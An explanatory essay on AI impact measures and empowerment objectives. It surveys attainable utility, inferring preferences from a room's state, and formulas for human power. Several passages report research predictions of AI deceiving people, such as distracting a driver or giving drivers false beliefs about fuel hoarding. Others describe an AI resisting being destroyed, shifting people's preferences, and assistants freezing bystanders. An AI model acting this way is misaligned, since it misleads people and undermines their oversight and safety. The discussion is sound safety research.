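Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that researchers went wrong by asking how different two world-states are, and recommends asking why people consider something a big deal. Losing your keys, failing an important exam and being locked in a room change very little physically, but each can matter a great deal because, he argues, it changes how well you can get what you want.

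One commenter, Kaj Sotala, illustrates this with a pile of money. If the money is fifty steps away, it makes little difference to you whether it is in front of you or behind you. If it is on the moon, moving it to another star system is an enormous physical change but makes no difference to you. In both cases, moving the money leaves you able to do the same things.

Another commenter objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to measure impact this way, and that if it had one, it was unclear what the impact measure would add. A third commenter replied that an impact measure doesn't need to be as accurate as a goal. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong goal may do terrible things, whereas the AUP experiments worked with random auxiliary goals. TurnTrout answered that the theory explains why people find things important, and that an AI needn't calculate this directly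 as long as it has no incentive to reduce people's abilities catastrophically.

A further objection was that any useful AI already represents the world in terms of what matters, so comparing its representations would give a good measure of impact without further work. That seems too optimistic, because what matters for the AI's task may not matter to people. For example, a robot that only has to cross a room could represent a vase as a small obstacle.

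The most serious difficulty is that people act on their beliefs, and they can be wrong about what they are able to do. If an AI protects people's own estimates of their prospects, it can do so by deceiving them. TurnTrout gives the example of a driver heading for a cliff. If the driver keeps thinking, they will notice the danger and become much more pessimistic, so the AI would distract them.

### Whose abilities?

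Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the *AI* can still do, which may differ from what people can still do. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, describes a simulated shared kitchen. A tall agent that protected its own ability to cook put the salt back on the top shelf, where the next, shorter cook took longer to reach it. An agent without allergies left traces of peanut that made the kitchen unusable for a cook with a peanut allergy. When the agent was rewarded instead for how well the next cook was likely to do, it put the salt within reach and took two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen.

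This approach also encouraged unrequested help, such as preheating the oven for someone who was about to bake. In a different simulation, the researchers gradually increased how much the agent cared about the next agent. At first it returned a shared key, which helped the next agent a lot at little loss to itself. Eventually it carried so much material for the next agent that their average reward fell. The researchers gave the agent accurate information about what the others wanted, which a real assistant would have to learn.

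### What a tidy room reveals

Impact measures seem sensible partly because most changes to a tidy room make it worse. Shah and colleagues explain that people have already arranged the room as they like it, so its state is evidence of what they want.

Suppose Alice has crossed a room with a vase in it 20 times. If she didn't care about the vase, she might have had a 10% chance of breaking it each time, so the chance of it surviving would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If she was careful, it would almost certainly have survived. An intact vase is about eight times as likely if she cares. Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence of her preferences, since dust settles without any effort from her.

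Shah and colleagues turn this into a general method. They give each state a reward θ · f(s), where f(s) lists features such as the number of broken vases, and θ says how much Alice cares about each one. If s₀ is the state the robot finds, they look for the θ that maximises

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ),

where the sum runs over all the pasts that could have led to s₀. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the reward for its stated task. The researchers compared it with a robot that used relative reachability.

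| What the robot finds | With relative reachability | With inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A vase on its path | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A moving toy train | Leaves it running | Leaves it running |
| Apples in a basket near some trees, and no instructions | Doesn't pick apples | Picks apples |
| A toy train that will need a new battery, which nobody mentioned | Lets it stop | Replaces the battery |
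| A vase that Alice never had reason to go near | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The last row follows from the vase calculation. If Alice never went near the vase, it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot did avoid this vase when the researchers made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then went past the vase.

This method learns which situations people prefer without seeing anybody choose, but it is still limited by what data can reveal. It assumes that reward depends only on states, and the researchers supplied the list of features and an accurate model of how the world works. In the battery example, the robot concluded that Alice wanted a running train and also that she disliked batteries, because either preference would explain why a battery was missing. The method also can't detect preferences that people never had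 to act on. For example, nobody had to put oxygen in the air, so the robot would not infer that people want it there.

A room may also be untidy because nobody had time to clean it. The inferred reward then favours leaving it as it is, even if Alice has just asked the robot to tidy up. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell her about such conflicts and ask what she wants. They also doubt whether it should pick apples without being asked, since it might do this instead of the task she gave it. A robot could use the same inference to protect the vase but only offer to pick apples.

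### Giving people more power

Some researchers want AI systems to increase what people can do, not only preserve it. They often use *empowerment*, a measure from information theory of how much control someone's actions give them over what happens next. When actions have predictable results, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Someone who can go to any of eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, but if a locked door confines them to one place, they have log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An AI that maximises a person's empowerment values situations by the options they give that person, so it would leave the front door unlocked even if nobody had assigned a score to locks.

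*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to programming assistants. An ordinary assistant may suggest a long block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. The paper's assistant learned to write only code that another language model could easily predict, and to stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to the comparison assistant. Participants also accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted less of what they had accepted.

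But empowerment can count options that don't matter to people. Suppose one control panel produces any of 1,024 patterns of coloured lights, and another lets someone choose any of four meals. The lights give 10 bits of empowerment and the meals give 2, so an AI that maximises empowerment would install the light panel even for someone who is hungry. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that such an AI can give people broad control over irrelevant things instead of an interface that would let them attain every goal they might have.

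Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals instead. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that they would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. If someone can achieve either of two goals for certain, their power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If they have a 50% chance at each of four goals, it is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0, so the formula favours reliable options over numerous ones. Heitzig and Potham describe C as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, but it measures the person's abilities and not the AI's.

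The formula P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI) combines people's scores, where I is each person's score in bits and ξ sets how much inequality matters. If ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the combined score is about −0.09. An AI with this objective would usually share resources equally.

An assistant that serves only one person has no such reason to consider others. For *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 small grid worlds in which an assistant helped a user while a bystander pursued their own goals. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of these worlds, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that worked out the user's goal and pursued it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 49% to 96%. The 96% came from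 assistants that could freeze the bystander, which they did whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. In a further test, assistants that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment harmed the bystander much less, but the user achieved less.

### Does this remove the incentive to manipulate?

An AI that maximises people's power still ranks situations and tries to bring about the ones it ranks higher. But it has less reason to make people want whatever is easy to provide than an AI that tries to satisfy their preferences. Heitzig and Potham's formula counts every possible goal, regardless of which one a person has, so changing what someone wants doesn't in itself raise the score.

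But changing what people want doesn't lower the score either. If an AI talks someone out of ever wanting to leave the house, the formula still counts them as free to leave. *Constructive Alignment* argues for this reason that empowerment has to cover people's beliefs and preferences as well as their surroundings. Heitzig and Potham also suggest that an AI could gradually learn which goals people have and give those more weight. This would make the AI more useful, but would again reward it for steering people towards easy goals.

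The AI could still raise its score by changing what people believe. Heitzig and Potham predict that their AI might give people false beliefs about each other when the truth would make everyone less able to reach their goals. During a fuel shortage, for instance, drivers who expect others to hoard will hoard too, so the AI might tell each driver that nobody else is hoarding. Heitzig and Potham also predict that the AI would usually let people pause it but would stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists similar effects.

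Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. That defence holds only if the score includes everything important, and the health maximiser depended on its table in the same way. Sharma and colleagues, who searched Claude's conversations for signs of disempowerment, treat a false belief as a loss of power in itself. Similarly, Heitzig and Potham propose a partial remedy, a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts they will do.

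AUP gives an AI less reason to manipulate people, because it adds a penalty to a task and doesn't reward the AI for improving anyone's situation. If the AI persuaded people to let it run for longer, its own abilities would grow and AUP would penalize it. But a conversation that changed somebody's political opinions might leave the AI's abilities almost unchanged. The AI would then receive little or no penalty, unless some of the auxiliary goals depended on what that person believed.
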